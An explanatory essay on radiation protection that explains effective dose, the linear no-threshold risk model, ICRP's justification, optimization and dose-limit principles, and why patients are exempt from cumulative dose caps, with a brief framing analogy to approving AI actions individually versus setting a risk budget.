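# Why patients are exempt from cumulative radiation dose limits, and what the exemption implies for AI action budgets

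## Radiation dose, cancer risk and the three rules of protection

Radiation protection is the set of rules and practices that protect people from ionizing radiation, which has enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms and so damage DNA. It covers nuclear power stations, X-ray departments and airline crews, who are exposed to stronger cosmic rays at altitude. For workers and the general public, the rules cap the total dose one person may receive. Patients have no such cap, though a doctor needs a good medical reason for each exposure and the hospital has to keep the dose down. People who supervise AI systems face a comparable choice between approving each action on its merits and giving the system a fixed total of risk to use up.

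The International Congress of Radiology set up the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) in 1928. The ICRP is an independent charity with no legal power, but almost all national regulators build their radiation rules on its advice. Its current general advice is *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection*.

### Organ dose and effective dose

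An ordinary X-ray sends one brief beam through the body and produces a flat shadow picture. In computed tomography (CT), an X-ray tube circles the patient while the table slides through the scanner, and a computer combines the measurements from all those angles into cross-sectional images. These images show far more than a flat picture does, but the scan exposes the patient to more radiation.

The basic physical measure of that radiation is absorbed dose, the energy deposited per unit mass of tissue. One gray (Gy) is one joule per kilogram, and most imaging doses are measured in milligrays (mGy), or thousandths of a gray. Organ dose is the absorbed dose averaged over a single organ. A chest CT gives the lungs a substantial dose and the bladder almost none, so fully describing one scan takes a long list of organ doses, and two such lists are hard to compare.

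Effective dose boils the list down to one number, in millisieverts (mSv). For X-rays the calculation is

E = Σ w × D,

where D is the dose to each organ in mGy and w is a weight for how readily radiation causes cancer or heritable damage there. ICRP assigns 0.12 each to the lungs, breasts, colon, stomach and red bone marrow, 0.04 to organs such as the liver and thyroid, and 0.01 to the brain and the skin. Over the whole body the weights add up to 1. So 10 mGy to every organ makes 10 mSv, while 10 mGy to the lungs and nothing elsewhere makes only 1.2 mSv. Two patients with the same effective dose may therefore have quite different organ doses.

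The table lists typical German doses from *Dosimetric quantities and effective dose in medical imaging* (Vano, Frija and colleagues, 2021) and how long it takes to receive the same dose from natural sources such as rocks, radon gas and cosmic rays.

| Source of exposure | Typical effective dose (mSv) | Equivalent natural background |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.02 | 3 days |
| One year of natural background | 2.1 | 1 year |
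| X-ray imaging of the heart's arteries | 3.1 | 1.5 years |
| CT of the chest | 5.1 | 2.4 years |
| CT of the abdomen and pelvis | 11 | 5.2 years |
| Repair of an aortic aneurysm through the blood vessels | 17 | 8 years |

A chest CT delivers about 250 times the dose of a chest X-ray. These figures are rough because no instrument can measure effective dose inside a patient. The scanner reports the average dose its settings would produce in a standard plastic cylinder, multiplied by the length of body scanned. Multiplying this by a conversion factor gives the estimated effective dose, in millisieverts, for a standard body. Vano and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 40% for a standard patient and warn that the typical values in the table may be off by more than a factor of five.

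### Tissue reactions and stochastic effects

Radiation does harm in two ways, and the rules treat them differently. At high doses, it kills enough cells to damage organs, causing injuries such as skin burns and cataracts. These injuries, called tissue reactions, appear only above a threshold dose and get worse as the dose rises. ICRP's nominal threshold for cataracts is 0.5 Gy (500 mGy) to the lens of the eye. Effective dose is unsuitable for assessing tissue reactions because it averages over the body, while a burn depends on the dose to one patch of skin.

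Stochastic effects occur by chance. A damaged cell survives and may cause a cancer years later. A higher dose makes the cancer more likely but no more severe. ICRP also counts heritable damage among these effects, but it estimates the risk from mouse studies because nobody has clearly shown such damage in humans.

The boundary between tissue reactions and stochastic effects is not always clear. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power and radioactive materials, cites research suggesting that cataracts may behave more like a stochastic effect. This matters little for CT because a diagnostic scan normally stays far below the thresholds for tissue reactions, so the argument over repeated scans is almost entirely about cancer.

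### From dose to risk

To put a number on the cancer risk, regulators use the linear no-threshold model. It is a single line of algebra:

R = kD.

In the linear model, R = kD, where R is the added lifetime probability of harm, D is the effective dose and k is a constant. Doubling the dose doubles the added risk, and no dose above zero is free of risk. Because the relationship is linear, doses from different sources can also be added to give a meaningful total.

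For k, ICRP estimates 5.5% per sievert for cancer and 0.2% for heritable effects, averaged over a whole population, and considers a rounded figure of about 5% good enough for protection. One sievert is 1,000 mSv. For a CT scan of 10 mSv, then,

R = 0.05 per Sv × 0.01 Sv = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

To measure harm, ICRP weights each type of cancer by how often it kills and how much it impairs survivors' lives. It treats the rounded coefficient as an approximate risk of death.

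Set against ordinary cancer, 1 in 2,000 is small. If 10,000 people each had such a scan, the model would predict about five deaths. In the United States roughly 2,000 of the same 10,000 will die of solid cancers anyway, going by the 20% baseline that the NRC takes from a National Academies review. No study of that size could pick out five extra deaths among 2,000, when smoking and diet alone move the total by far more. (The sum is good for a sense of scale only. ICRP advises against forecasting deaths by multiplying trivial doses across large populations.)

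So k has to be estimated from people who received higher doses. The main source is the long-running study of atomic bomb survivors, in whom the risk of solid cancer is proportional to dose down to about 100 mGy. Below that, chance variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect. ICRP extends the line to zero, but first halves the slope for solid cancers because it judges that low doses, or doses spread over time, do less damage per unit.

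Scientists have long disputed whether the line runs straight to zero. Critics point out that cells repair broken DNA and may adapt to low doses, which could make a small dose less harmful than the line implies, or harmless. The NRC's staff gave the usual reply in 2012, which is that a true threshold could exist only if repair worked perfectly at low doses or a single track of radiation could do no damage. They thought both unlikely. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to reconsider the model. The NRC kept the linear relationship in the rule it proposed in July 2026, because it had found no alternative with scientific consensus behind it. It also cited a 2020 analysis that put any threshold at no more than 10 mSv, about the dose from one abdominal CT. The linear model therefore remains a cautious working assumption, with fair support at 100 mSv and very little direct evidence for or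 against it at 5 mSv.

### Why 1 in 2,000 is not a patient's own risk

The 1 in 2,000 risk from a 10 mSv scan is a population average and does not measure a particular patient's risk. ICRP calculates effective dose for a "Reference Person", a standard body averaged over the two sexes, and derives k by averaging over both sexes, all ages and several populations. It recommends applying k only to whole populations and advises against using effective dose to work out afterwards how an exposure affected a particular person.

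Age affects the risk most, because a cancer that takes decades to develop threatens a child more than an 80-year-old. Vano and colleagues report that, per unit of dose, children under ten have about twice the lifetime risk of people in their thirties, while patients in their sixties have about half and those in their eighties about a tenth. Sex also matters, mainly because of breast cancer. People who have CT scans are not representative of the public, since their ages vary with the type of examination.

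Even for a standard patient, the true risk could be three times higher or lower, so an estimate of 1 in 2,000 has a range from about 1 in 670 to 1 in 6,000. The range is even wider for a real person. Effective dose is still useful for comparing a CT with a chest X-ray, or for telling a patient the order of magnitude of her risk, but it is a poor guide to what will happen to her.

### Justification, optimization and dose limits

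Justification, one of the three principles in ICRP's system, requires that any decision which changes people's exposure "should do more good than harm". It does not require proof that the chosen option is the best one available. A government usually makes this judgement for a new reactor, on behalf of society as a whole, while the medical practitioner makes it for a scan.

The next rule, optimization, applies once an exposure has passed that test. The people in charge of the radiation source must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), taking economic and social factors into account. In medicine, the dose must still be high enough to serve its purpose, because a scan too faint to read exposes the patient without benefit.

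The third principle is the dose limit, a legal cap on the total that one person receives from regulated sources. Optimization applies to doses below that cap. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA and that the NRC proposes to drop it too, while leaving the dose limits unchanged. The NRC argues that "reasonably" no longer restrains ALARA in practice, so plants spend heavily on tiny dose reductions. It would replace ALARA with fixed dose levels below the limit, each of which triggers stricter precautions.

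Justification and optimization apply to a source of radiation, such as a reactor or an X-ray procedure. Dose limitation applies to a person, and it is the only one of the three principles that requires adding up the doses that person has received from different sources.

The dose limit depends on why the person was exposed, and ICRP distinguishes three classes of exposure. Occupational exposure is what workers receive through their jobs and for which the employer can reasonably be held responsible. Medical exposure is what patients receive during diagnosis or treatment. Public exposure is everything else, most of it from natural sources. Each exposure is classified separately, so a hospital radiographer can receive all three kinds in one week. If she has a broken wrist X-rayed, that dose does not count toward her occupational limit.

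ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, a page of ICRP's online reference work, lists the current values, all of them on top of natural background.

| Quantity | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dose | 20 mSv a year averaged over 5 years, and no more than 50 mSv in any one year | 1 mSv a year |
| Dose to the lens of the eye | 20 mSv a year averaged over 5 years, and no more than 50 mSv in any one year | 15 mSv a year |
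| Dose to the skin | 500 mSv a year | 50 mSv a year |

The limits on effective dose are meant to keep the risk of cancer tolerable, and the limits for the eye and skin are meant to prevent tissue reactions. Because the effective dose limit for workers is averaged over five years, a worker may receive 40 mSv in one year if the other four years together add no more than 60 mSv. In special circumstances, a member of the public may also exceed 1 mSv in a single year if the five-year average does not. Once a worker declares a pregnancy, the fetus should receive no more than about 1 mSv over the remaining months.

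The United States still allows workers to receive 50 mSv every year. In 1990 ICRP lowered its recommended limit for workers to an average of 20 mSv a year, but the NRC chose not to follow when it rewrote its rules in 1991, and in 2012 its commissioners rejected a staff proposal to prepare for a reduction.

The table has no column for patients because ICRP sets no dose limit for medical exposure. Suppose a man comes into hospital with a dangerously swollen aorta, the body's main artery. He has a CT of the abdomen and pelvis (11 mSv), and the same day surgeons repair the artery through his blood vessels under X-ray guidance (17 mSv). His total of 28 mSv is more than the yearly average ICRP allows a nuclear worker, and 28 times the yearly limit for a member of the public. The operating room staff must count the scattered radiation they receive against their limits, but no limit applies to the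 patient's dose, so the hospital has broken no rule.

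## Who is exempt, who is not, and how the rule came about

### The wording of the exemption

The man with the swollen aorta could receive 28 mSv in a day because the dose limits don't apply to patients' medical exposure. In paragraph 203 of its 2007 recommendations, ICRP advises that nobody's total dose from regulated sources should exceed the limits in planned exposure situations "other than medical exposure of patients". A planned exposure situation is one in which people can arrange protection before they use the radiation, as in a power station or an X-ray room. Paragraph 243 repeats the exemption.

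ICRP's *Radiological Protection in Medicine* (2007), a companion report on hospitals, also rules out dose constraints for patients. A dose constraint is a planning ceiling, lower than the dose limit, on the dose one person should receive from one source. Exceeding it prompts a review of the protection but, unlike exceeding a dose limit, doesn't break the rules. ICRP rejects both limits and constraints for patients because they "would often do more harm than good". Many patients have an illness that threatens them more than the radiation does. ICRP relies instead on justification and optimization to keep patients' doses down.

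ICRP can only advise, so the exemption takes effect through other bodies' rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes the International Basic Safety Standards, and seven other organizations, including the World Health Organization and the European Commission, co-sponsor the current edition, *Radiation Protection and Safety of Radiation Sources* (2014). It exempts medical exposures from dose limits but still requires hospitals to justify and optimize those exposures.

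European Union countries must follow Euratom Directive 2013/59. Article 5 requires them to base their law on justification, optimization and dose limitation, but adds that "Dose limits shall not apply to medical exposures." Under the same article, optimization for workers and the public means keeping down the size of each dose, the likelihood of exposure and the number of people exposed, while for patients it concerns only the size of the dose, which must suit the medical purpose. A hospital can therefore meet the optimization requirement while scanning more people every year, and only the justification requirement rules out a needless scan.

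ICRP exempts patients, while the IAEA and Euratom exempt the slightly broader category of "medical exposures". ICRP defines that category to include also relatives who knowingly accept some radiation while helping a patient, and volunteers in medical research. ICRP wants dose constraints for both groups.

### From a national allowance to an exemption

Patients' X-rays once counted toward a proposed national total for radiation dose. In June 1956 the National Academy of Sciences (1956), which advises the US government on science, announced the results of a year-long study of radiation. Its genetics committee worried mainly about mutations in reproductive cells, which parents pass on to their children. The committee believed that even a small dose could cause these mutations and that the damage grew with the total dose.

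The committee therefore proposed that the average American's reproductive organs should receive no more than 10 roentgens (an older unit; 10 roentgens give soft tissue roughly 100 mGy) above natural background from conception to age 30. It chose 30 because about half of American children were born to parents of that age or younger.

The National Academy of Sciences estimated that medical and dental X-rays were already using about three roentgens of the average citizen's allowance, which left seven for fallout, nuclear power and everything else. It wanted doctors and dentists to use X-rays only as much as medically necessary, and it wanted someone to keep a record of every person's lifetime dose. This was an early proposal for the dose tracking that specialists still argue about.

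Because the 10 roentgens were an average over the population, one patient could receive far more if others received less. The committee proposed a separate individual cap of 50 roentgens by age 30. It is less clear whether medical doses could exceed this cap. A US government summary states it once with an exception for "clear cut medical reasons" and once without. The summary is apparently part of an analysis that the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) prepared for the president's disarmament committee.

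There was good reason to count medical X-rays, because if one caused a mutation in a patient's eggs or sperm, the harm would fall on descendants who had never needed the X-ray. The geneticists also recognized that restricting medical X-rays too much would lead to poorer diagnosis and less effective treatment.

The Academy returned to the subject in 1960 and saw no reason to change its chief recommendations, according to *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout*, a record of US congressional hearings. It still advised people to avoid radiation whenever possible, except for necessary medical and dental exposures. It also kept the average of 10 roentgens, which it described as a total for "manmade radiation", so necessary X-rays apparently still counted toward it.

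ICRP had issued recommendations since 1928, including a set adopted in 1958 and another published in 1966 and amended twice. *Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1977) replaced the earlier basic recommendations and set out the patient exemption with its reasons. ICRP argued that a patient is "himself the direct recipient of the benefit", so the limits for workers and the public are inappropriate for patients. Some medical exposures could justify a much higher risk than ICRP would accept for either group. Doctors still had to avoid unnecessary exposures and use the smallest dose consistent with the medical benefit.

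This argument works better for cancer than for the hereditary damage that worried the geneticists in 1956. A patient who gets cancer from a scan also had the benefit of the scan, but a grandchild who inherits a harmful mutation did not. ICRP adopted the exemption before that worry faded, and in 1977 it still gave the reproductive organs a quarter of the total weight when it combined organ doses into a whole-body figure. Its estimate of hereditary risk has since fallen to a small fraction of its estimate for cancer, so the objection is now much weaker.

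According to the January 2007 draft of ICRP's *Radiological Protection in Medicine*, ICRP suggested in 1990 that professional bodies or regulators consider dose constraints, or levels that trigger an investigation, for some common diagnostic examinations. Doctors could exceed them on sound clinical grounds, and they would have applied to each examination, not to a patient's total dose. In 1996 ICRP separated constraints from investigation levels. The diagnostic reference level became a benchmark for finding unusually high doses and did not constrain individual patients' doses.

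By 2007 ICRP had rejected both dose constraints and dose limits for patients. It had introduced constraints in 1990 to stop a few people from bearing much more radiation than average in a scheme that benefited everyone. It considered them unnecessary for patients because the same person receives both the radiation and the benefit. It rejected limits because they could make diagnosis or treatment less effective.

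ICRP is now revising its 2007 recommendations. Until it replaces them, the exemption stands as they word it.

### Volunteers and carers

The table shows how ICRP treats people at the edge of the exemption, with an ordinary patient in the top row for comparison.

| Person exposed | Who mainly benefits | Numerical restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with symptoms | The patient | None |
| Research volunteer with no medical need | Society | A constraint that depends on the value of the study |
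| Adult caring for a patient after radioactive treatment | The patient and the carer | A constraint of 5 mSv per episode |
| Healthy person in a screening programme | The person screened, and sometimes the community | None |
| Person X-rayed for an insurer or a court | Often the insurer or the court | None, but ICRP presumes the X-ray unjustified |
| Fetus of a pregnant patient | Mainly the mother | None |
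| Fetus of a pregnant radiation worker | Mainly the mother and her employer | About 1 mSv after she declares the pregnancy |

Some research volunteers who need no diagnosis or treatment swallow or inhale a small amount of radioactive material so that scientists can see how the body handles it. The 2007 draft of ICRP's *Radiological Protection in Medicine* points out that these volunteers have no dose limit, which is one reason it recommends a constraint. The more valuable the study is to society, the higher the constraint can be. The draft also requires that volunteers make a free and informed choice, and that an ethics committee have the power to change the study.

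In 1977, ICRP set stricter conditions for research on children and others who cannot give true consent. Researchers should expose them only to a low dose, around a tenth of the public limit, and only if the people legally responsible for them agree. These conditions applied to research that offers the participant no benefit. If a new treatment might help the people who try it, ICRP judged their exposure like any other medical exposure, but asked for a thorough review because the method was experimental.

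Carers have more to gain. Some treatments, particularly those that use radioactive iodine, leave enough radioactivity in the patient to expose people nearby. ICRP considers 5 mSv a reasonable constraint for an adult who looks after such a patient, and it allows more where there is good reason, as for the parents of a very sick child. The constraint applies separately to the period after each release from hospital, so a woman who nurses her husband through two treatments in a year could receive 10 mSv without exceeding it. The ordinary public limit of 1 mSv a year applies to their young children and to a friend who visits but does not help with his care.

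Working or lying near a patient does not make someone exempt. For example, the IAEA treats a ward nurse's exposure as public exposure if a technologist occasionally uses a mobile X-ray machine on the ward, while a nurse who assists in X-ray-guided procedures counts as a radiation worker. A patient in the next bed has no special status either. ICRP's 1977 definition of medical exposure explicitly excluded the radiation that one patient receives from another.

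These figures follow a rough scale for choosing constraints, in which ICRP accepts more radiation when the exposed person stands to gain more. People who get little or no benefit from a source, such as the neighbours of a nuclear power station, should have a constraint of 1 mSv a year or less. For people who benefit from the situation, though not necessarily from the radiation itself, the constraint should be between 1 and 20 mSv. This group includes carers, who want to be with the patient, and workers, who want the job. Patients benefit from the radiation itself and have no constraint. Examinations for insurers and the exposure of a patient's fetus fit this pattern less well.

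### Screening and examinations for other people's purposes

Healthy people who attend a screening programme are exempt from dose limits in much the same way as sick people. The IAEA counts some people without symptoms as patients. Japan's Ministry of the Environment, in *Principles of Radiological Protection* (2013), extends the exemption to health checkups, arguing that a limit could keep people from examinations they need.

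The main safeguard is justification. ICRP presumes that mass screening is unjustified unless its advantages outweigh its costs and harms, including the harm from radiation. Health authorities have to consider how likely the test is to find the disease and whether they can treat the cases it finds. For some diseases, they can also count the benefit to the community of controlling the disease. ICRP had already warned in 1977 that screening would often make sense only for particular groups, and that organizers should keep checking whether it found enough serious disease to be worth continuing.

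These tests allow some kinds of screening. In its 2007 draft, ICRP accepted X-ray screening for breast cancer in certain groups. But it also found that healthy people were increasingly having CT scans, some without a doctor's referral, and that the scientific literature did not justify this.

The draft illustrates the danger with a 45-year-old who has a whole-body CT every year for 30 years. At 10 to 100 mGy a scan, the tissues would receive a total of 300 to 3,000 mGy, and studies have found more cancer among people exposed to such totals. No dose limit would stop these scans at any point, so someone would have to decide that a scan was not worth having and refuse it.

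Insurers, employers and courts sometimes want an X-ray of a person who has no medical reason for one. ICRP now considers such examinations unjustified unless they are expected to reveal something useful about the person's health or support an important criminal investigation. In almost every case a clinician must also evaluate the image. ICRP was less strict in 1977. It noted that these examinations could benefit the employer, the insurer or a third party as well as the person examined, and asked only that the decision take all of this into account.

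ICRP acknowledges in the draft that the insurer usually gains most from an insurance X-ray. It adds that an X-ray a doctor orders to guard against malpractice claims may do little for the patient. ICRP's reasoning about research volunteers would imply a dose constraint for anyone exposed mainly for someone else's benefit. But within medical exposure, ICRP reserves constraints for volunteers and carers, and for insurance X-rays it relies on the presumption that they should not happen. That works only if the person who approves the X-ray takes the presumption seriously.

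### Unborn children, rescuers and workers who fall ill

Pregnancy is the clearest case in which the exemption allows one person to be exposed for the benefit of another. The 1 mSv restriction that protects a pregnant radiation worker's fetus applies only to exposure from her work. If the same woman needs an abdominal CT, no limit applies to the fetus, because ICRP counts the fetal dose as part of the mother's medical exposure.

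ICRP argues that when a pregnant woman medically needs a diagnostic examination, going without it is almost always a greater risk to her than the examination is to the fetus. It also finds that most correctly performed examinations cause no measurable increase in malformations or deaths. It assumes that a fetus is about as sensitive as a young child to the cancer-causing effects of radiation. The mother has a right to know the possible effects on the fetus before she decides. The argument is reasonable, but it requires weighing her benefit against someone else's risk, which the usual argument for exempting patients does not.

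ICRP also waives dose limits outside medicine, for informed volunteers who are trying to save lives or prevent a catastrophe. These rescuers accept the radiation for other people's benefit, so personal benefit is not ICRP's only reason for dropping a limit. In an emergency, the rescuer's consent and the size of the danger can be enough. Once the urgent work is over, the people who do the cleanup and recovery count as ordinary radiation workers, and the limits for those workers apply again.

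In 1977 ICRP explained why a radiation worker's own medical scans do not count toward her occupational dose limit. Under the linear model, a year's work adds the same risk whether or not she has had a scan, so the scan is no reason to reduce the dose she may receive at work. ICRP treats natural background radiation the same way and does not lower the limit for workers who live where there is more of it.

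Medical and occupational doses are counted separately even when the employer asks for the examination. In 1977 ICRP classed X-rays for the medical surveillance of workers as medical exposure, so they did not count toward the work limit. It made an exception for a worker who has had heavy medical irradiation of one part of the body and whose job would expose the same part substantially. A medical authority should review her working conditions, because tissue reactions have a threshold and the two doses together might cross it.

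## Why a cap suits workers and not patients

A radiographer's radiation dose is capped at work but not when she is a patient, although a millisievert adds about the same cancer risk in both cases. ICRP defends the difference by pointing out that the patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit. That benefit varies enormously from one scan to the next, and a cap on total dose doesn't account for it. The sickest patients would reach a cap first because they need the most scans.

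### The argument from benefit

According to ICRP's online guide for clinicians, *Information for healthcare providers*, justifying a scan differs from justifying other uses of radiation because the risk and benefit generally fall on the same person. A doctor can weigh a patient's likely gain against their likely loss, but people who live near a new reactor may lose even if the country as a whole gains.

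Medical radiation may benefit a patient only slightly, or it may save the patient's life. ICRP's 2007 draft on medicine gives the example of a chest X-ray for suspected pneumonia, which may do little more than make the doctor surer of a diagnosis she had already reached. At the other extreme, radiotherapy uses high doses to kill a cancer that might otherwise kill the patient. A cap low enough to restrain CT scanning would rule out radiotherapy altogether. The benefit varies just as much among scans of the same type, so nobody could tell from the dose which scans were worth having. For example, two men may each receive 11 mSv from an abdominal CT, and one scan finds a leaking aorta while the other confirms what an ultrasound showed the week before.

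A nuclear worker's dose is a by-product of the job, and the employer can reduce it by adding shielding, shortening the task or giving part of the work to a colleague. Doctors give a patient's dose on purpose, and nobody else can be scanned in the patient's place.

Most healthy people would never notice a cap of 100 mSv. The man with the swollen aorta used up 28 mSv in a day. If his doctors then wanted an abdominal CT every year, at 11 mSv each, the seventh would take him past 100 mSv. Many patients like him are old, and age lowers the cancer risk from each scan. So a cap would often refuse scans to people with a great deal to gain and little to lose. (Young people with long illnesses are the hard case, because they may need many scans and also have decades in which a cancer could develop.)

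Refusing a scan because of past radiation dose can harm the patient even when another test is available. According to *Proper Use of Radiation Dose Metric Tracking for Patients Undergoing Medical Imaging*, a set of questions and answers that the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) revised in 2024, a doctor who chooses a different test to reduce dose may overlook poor kidney function, a metal implant, the need for sedation, or the chance that the substitute will miss the disease.

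These harms are behind ICRP's judgement that dose limits on patients would often do more harm than good. A limit would benefit a patient if it happened to stop a pointless scan, but ICRP's claim is that it would stop too many useful ones.

### Approval with an accurate judge

A small model makes the claim more exact. Suppose a patient's doctors consider a series of scans. Scan i has a benefit bᵢ and a risk rᵢ, both in the same unit, such as a change in the patient's chance of dying. The benefit is the gain over the best alternative, which may be an ultrasound or simply waiting. The doctors approve the scan when

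bᵢ > rᵢ.

The total net value of the scans they approve is

V = Σ (bᵢ − rᵢ),

and every term in the sum is positive, because they have refused all the others.

Now suppose the hospital adds a cap on the patient's total dose. If her doctors judge each scan accurately, the cap cannot raise V by stopping a useless scan, because they have already refused the useless ones. The cap has no effect unless she reaches it. She is then worse off, because she loses at least one scan that her doctors would have approved, and V falls by bᵢ − rᵢ for each scan lost.

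In *Expert panel on monitoring radiation doses from recurrent medical diagnostic procedures* (Frush, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), Stanford radiologist David Larson argues for the same rule without the algebra. He considers an examination warranted if the likely benefit of the new information outweighs its costs and risks, whatever has happened to the patient before. Earlier scans still affect the decision through bᵢ. If a patient had a good head CT at another hospital this morning, a second one this afternoon will probably add nothing.

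The model assumes that doctors always judge correctly whether the benefit exceeds the risk. Real doctors are sometimes wrong, and the worse their judgement is, the stronger the case for a cap. The model also assumes that rᵢ does not depend on the patient's previous radiation dose, as the linear model implies.

### The eleventh scan

Suppose a patient has had ten CT scans of 10 mSv each in a hospital that caps patients' doses at 100 mSv, the most a worker may receive in five years under ICRP's limit. Suppose also that she now has a sudden illness, and an eleventh scan would cut her chance of dying by one percentage point, from 5% to 4%. At ICRP's rounded coefficient of 5% per sievert, the scan would add a cancer risk of about 0.05%.

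Among 10,000 such patients, the scan would prevent 100 deaths and might cause about five, so the benefit is about 20 times the risk. Under the cap, the hospital would have to refuse all 10,000 scans, and about 95 more patients would die than if it had done them.

The answer would be the same even if the risk estimate were much too low. If the true risk were three times as high, it would be 0.15%. If the patient were also a child three times as sensitive as the average person, it would be 0.45%, still less than half the benefit. The patient's first ten scans have already added a risk of about 0.5%, which refusing the eleventh would not reduce.

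The table compares this scan with three others, again with illustrative figures. Each delivers 10 mSv and adds a cancer risk of 0.05%.

| Scan | Cut in the chance of death | Accurate case-by-case approval | A 100 mSv cap on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, useful | 1% | Approve | Allow |
| First, nearly useless | 0.01% | Refuse | Allow |
| Eleventh, useful | 1% | Approve | Block |
| Eleventh, nearly useless | 0.01% | Refuse | Block |

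The cap allows or blocks scans according to the order in which they come. Nobody proposes using a cap without medical judgement, so the fair comparison is between approval alone and approval with a cap. These differ only in the third row, where the cap gives the wrong result.

A cap could also harm patients long before they reached it. A careful doctor might refuse a worthwhile fourth scan to save some of the patient's allowance for an emergency. The dose saved would be of no use to anyone else, whereas rationing donor kidneys makes sense because a kidney that one patient does not receive can go to another.

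### What the limit does for workers

Radiation workers wear dosimeters, small devices that record their exposure, and a worker who exceeds the limit has to stop working with radiation for a time. AAPM explains why workers' doses should be added up and patients' should not. It says that the risks do accumulate over a person's life, even though the risk from a single exposure does not depend on earlier ones. But workers "do not derive medical benefit" from their exposure, and AAPM calls this the primary reason for limiting it. Regulators set the limits so that working with radiation is about as risky as other jobs that people regard as safe.

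Risk accumulates for patients too, so accumulation cannot be the reason for treating them differently. AAPM's whole distinction rests on the benefit.

The comparison with safe jobs goes back to ICRP's 1977 recommendations, according to *About the Tolerability of Radiological Risk*, a talk by ICRP's then vice-chair (Lochard, 2019). For the public, ICRP compared radiation risks with everyday ones, such as those of public transport. In 1990 it turned to a model that classed risks as unacceptable, tolerable or acceptable, and set the dose limit at the boundary between the first two. The model drew on two British reports of the 1980s. On the scale Lochard takes from them, the highest tolerable risk of death is about 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker and about 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public.

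The limit of 20 mSv a year fits this scale fairly well. ICRP's *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991) put the risk of fatal cancer for adult workers at 4% per sievert, a little below the 5% for a population that includes children. A year at the limit therefore adds

0.04 per Sv × 0.02 Sv = 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250.

The match is rough, because cancer from this year's radiation may kill a worker in 30 years, while a fatal fall from a ladder kills a worker this year. The limit also renews, so someone who received 20 mSv every year from age 18 to 65 would end with 940 mSv and an added risk of nearly 4% without ever breaking the rule. The worker's limit therefore restrains how fast risk builds up and is much looser than a fixed lifetime budget. ICRP accepts that choosing a limit involves social judgements, which may differ between societies.

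The limit also spreads risk more fairly among workers. Suppose that repairing a pipe in a nuclear plant involves a total dose of 100 mSv. One skilled welder could take the whole dose, with an added cancer risk of 0.4%, or five welders could take 20 mSv each, with an added risk of 0.08% each. Under the linear model, the expected number of cancers is the same either way. The limit forces the plant to use five welders, so that no one person carries all the risk. A patient can't share the dose from a scan with anyone else.

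### Wages and consent

One objection is that workers benefit too, since they earn wages and chose the job. Ioannis Sechopoulos, a medical physicist on the panel that Frush and colleagues published, goes further than AAPM and argues that the worker "draws no benefit from this exposure". ICRP gives a better answer by distinguishing between benefiting from a situation and benefiting from the radiation itself.

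A welder exposed to radiation at work would be better off without it, since he would repair the same pipe for the same pay. Reducing a worker's dose therefore does him no harm as long as he keeps his job. But a patient in a scanner needs the radiation to produce the image she came for, so her dose can be reduced only so far before the scan stops being useful.

This reply is good but incomplete. Suppose a plant offers a welder double pay for a job that will give her 60 mSv. The added risk of fatal cancer is about 1 in 400, and she might sensibly decide that the money is worth it. On her own valuation, the rule bᵢ > rᵢ would let her take the job, but the limit forbids it.

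The better reason to forbid a worker from agreeing to a higher dose is that her employer decides how much to spend on shielding and saves money when workers accept more radiation. Without a limit, plants could compete by paying people to take doses that a thicker wall would have stopped. A limit pushes employers to build the thicker wall instead. This reasoning doesn't apply to patients, because X-rays have to reach the organ the doctor wants to see.

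Consent is a weak basis for the distinction, because workers often give better-informed consent than patients do. ICRP wants people who work in controlled radiation areas to be well informed and specially trained. According to ICRP's draft, doctors usually seek little informed consent from patients for a chest X-ray, more for a procedure guided by X-rays, and a high level, typically in writing, only before most radiotherapy. A patient who arrives unconscious after a car crash cannot consent at all, but may badly need the scan.

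### Cancers that come decades later

The patient benefits from a scan now, and any cancer it causes will probably come much later. The person who benefits and the person who gets the cancer are still the same in the way that matters here. If scans save the life of a girl of ten, she is alive at 60 because of them, even if they have given her cancer. This is true even though her parents agreed to the scans and she may feel that she has little in common with the girl she was.

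Delay also makes the harm smaller when it is measured in years of life. ICRP accounted for this in 1990 by giving more weight to cancers that shorten life more. In the example of the eleventh scan, suppose the patient is 40 and would otherwise live to 80. Lowering her chance of dying now by one percentage point gains her an average of 0.01 × 40 years, or about five months. If a cancer caused by the scan would shorten her life by 15 years, then at a risk of 0.05% she loses an average of 0.0005 × 15 years, or about three days.

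Delay is more of a problem for the doctor's judgement. She will know within hours whether the scan found anything, but she will almost certainly never learn whether it caused a cancer, so she can easily treat that harm as zero. That is a reason to estimate rᵢ honestly when approving the scan, and a cap would not provide that estimate.

### Who judges the benefit, and who else gains

Most patients cannot judge the benefit of a scan and have to trust the doctor who recommends it. The doctor may have little evidence of the benefit either, so bᵢ is usually an educated guess. ICRP's draft describes the benefit of a diagnostic test as extremely difficult to measure, and names mammography as one of the few areas of diagnostic radiology studied carefully enough for a reasonable comparison of costs and benefits.

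For a very sick patient, a guess may be good enough. The doctor only has to know whether the benefit is larger than the risk, and when one is 20 times the other she can be badly wrong about both and still decide correctly. Guessing is less reliable for healthy people and patients with vague symptoms, because the benefit may be as small as the risk. Few doctors can judge those cases as accurately as the model assumes. But a cap wouldn't reduce the guesswork, because a dose total doesn't measure the benefit.

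A more serious worry is profit. ICRP warns in its draft that imaging can be a major source of income for hospitals and clinics, which gives them a reason to encourage more scans than good medicine requires. A patient who has a needless scan for the clinic's profit is in much the same position as a worker, because she bears a risk for someone else's gain. The argument from benefit does not justify leaving her unprotected. ICRP's committee on medicine disapproved of the practice as a breach of medical ethics, but the financial incentive remains.

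A cap would still be a clumsy remedy. Under a 100 mSv cap, a clinic could sell a healthy customer ten needless scans of 10 mSv each but would have to turn away a cancer patient who needed her eleventh. It would make more sense to stop paying people for the scans they order, or to have someone with no financial stake approve the scans. A legal cap would also give insurers an excuse to refuse scans. Sechopoulos fears that they could use patients' dose records to justify paying for a cheaper ultrasound when a CT is the right test.

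## Whether past dose makes the next exposure more dangerous

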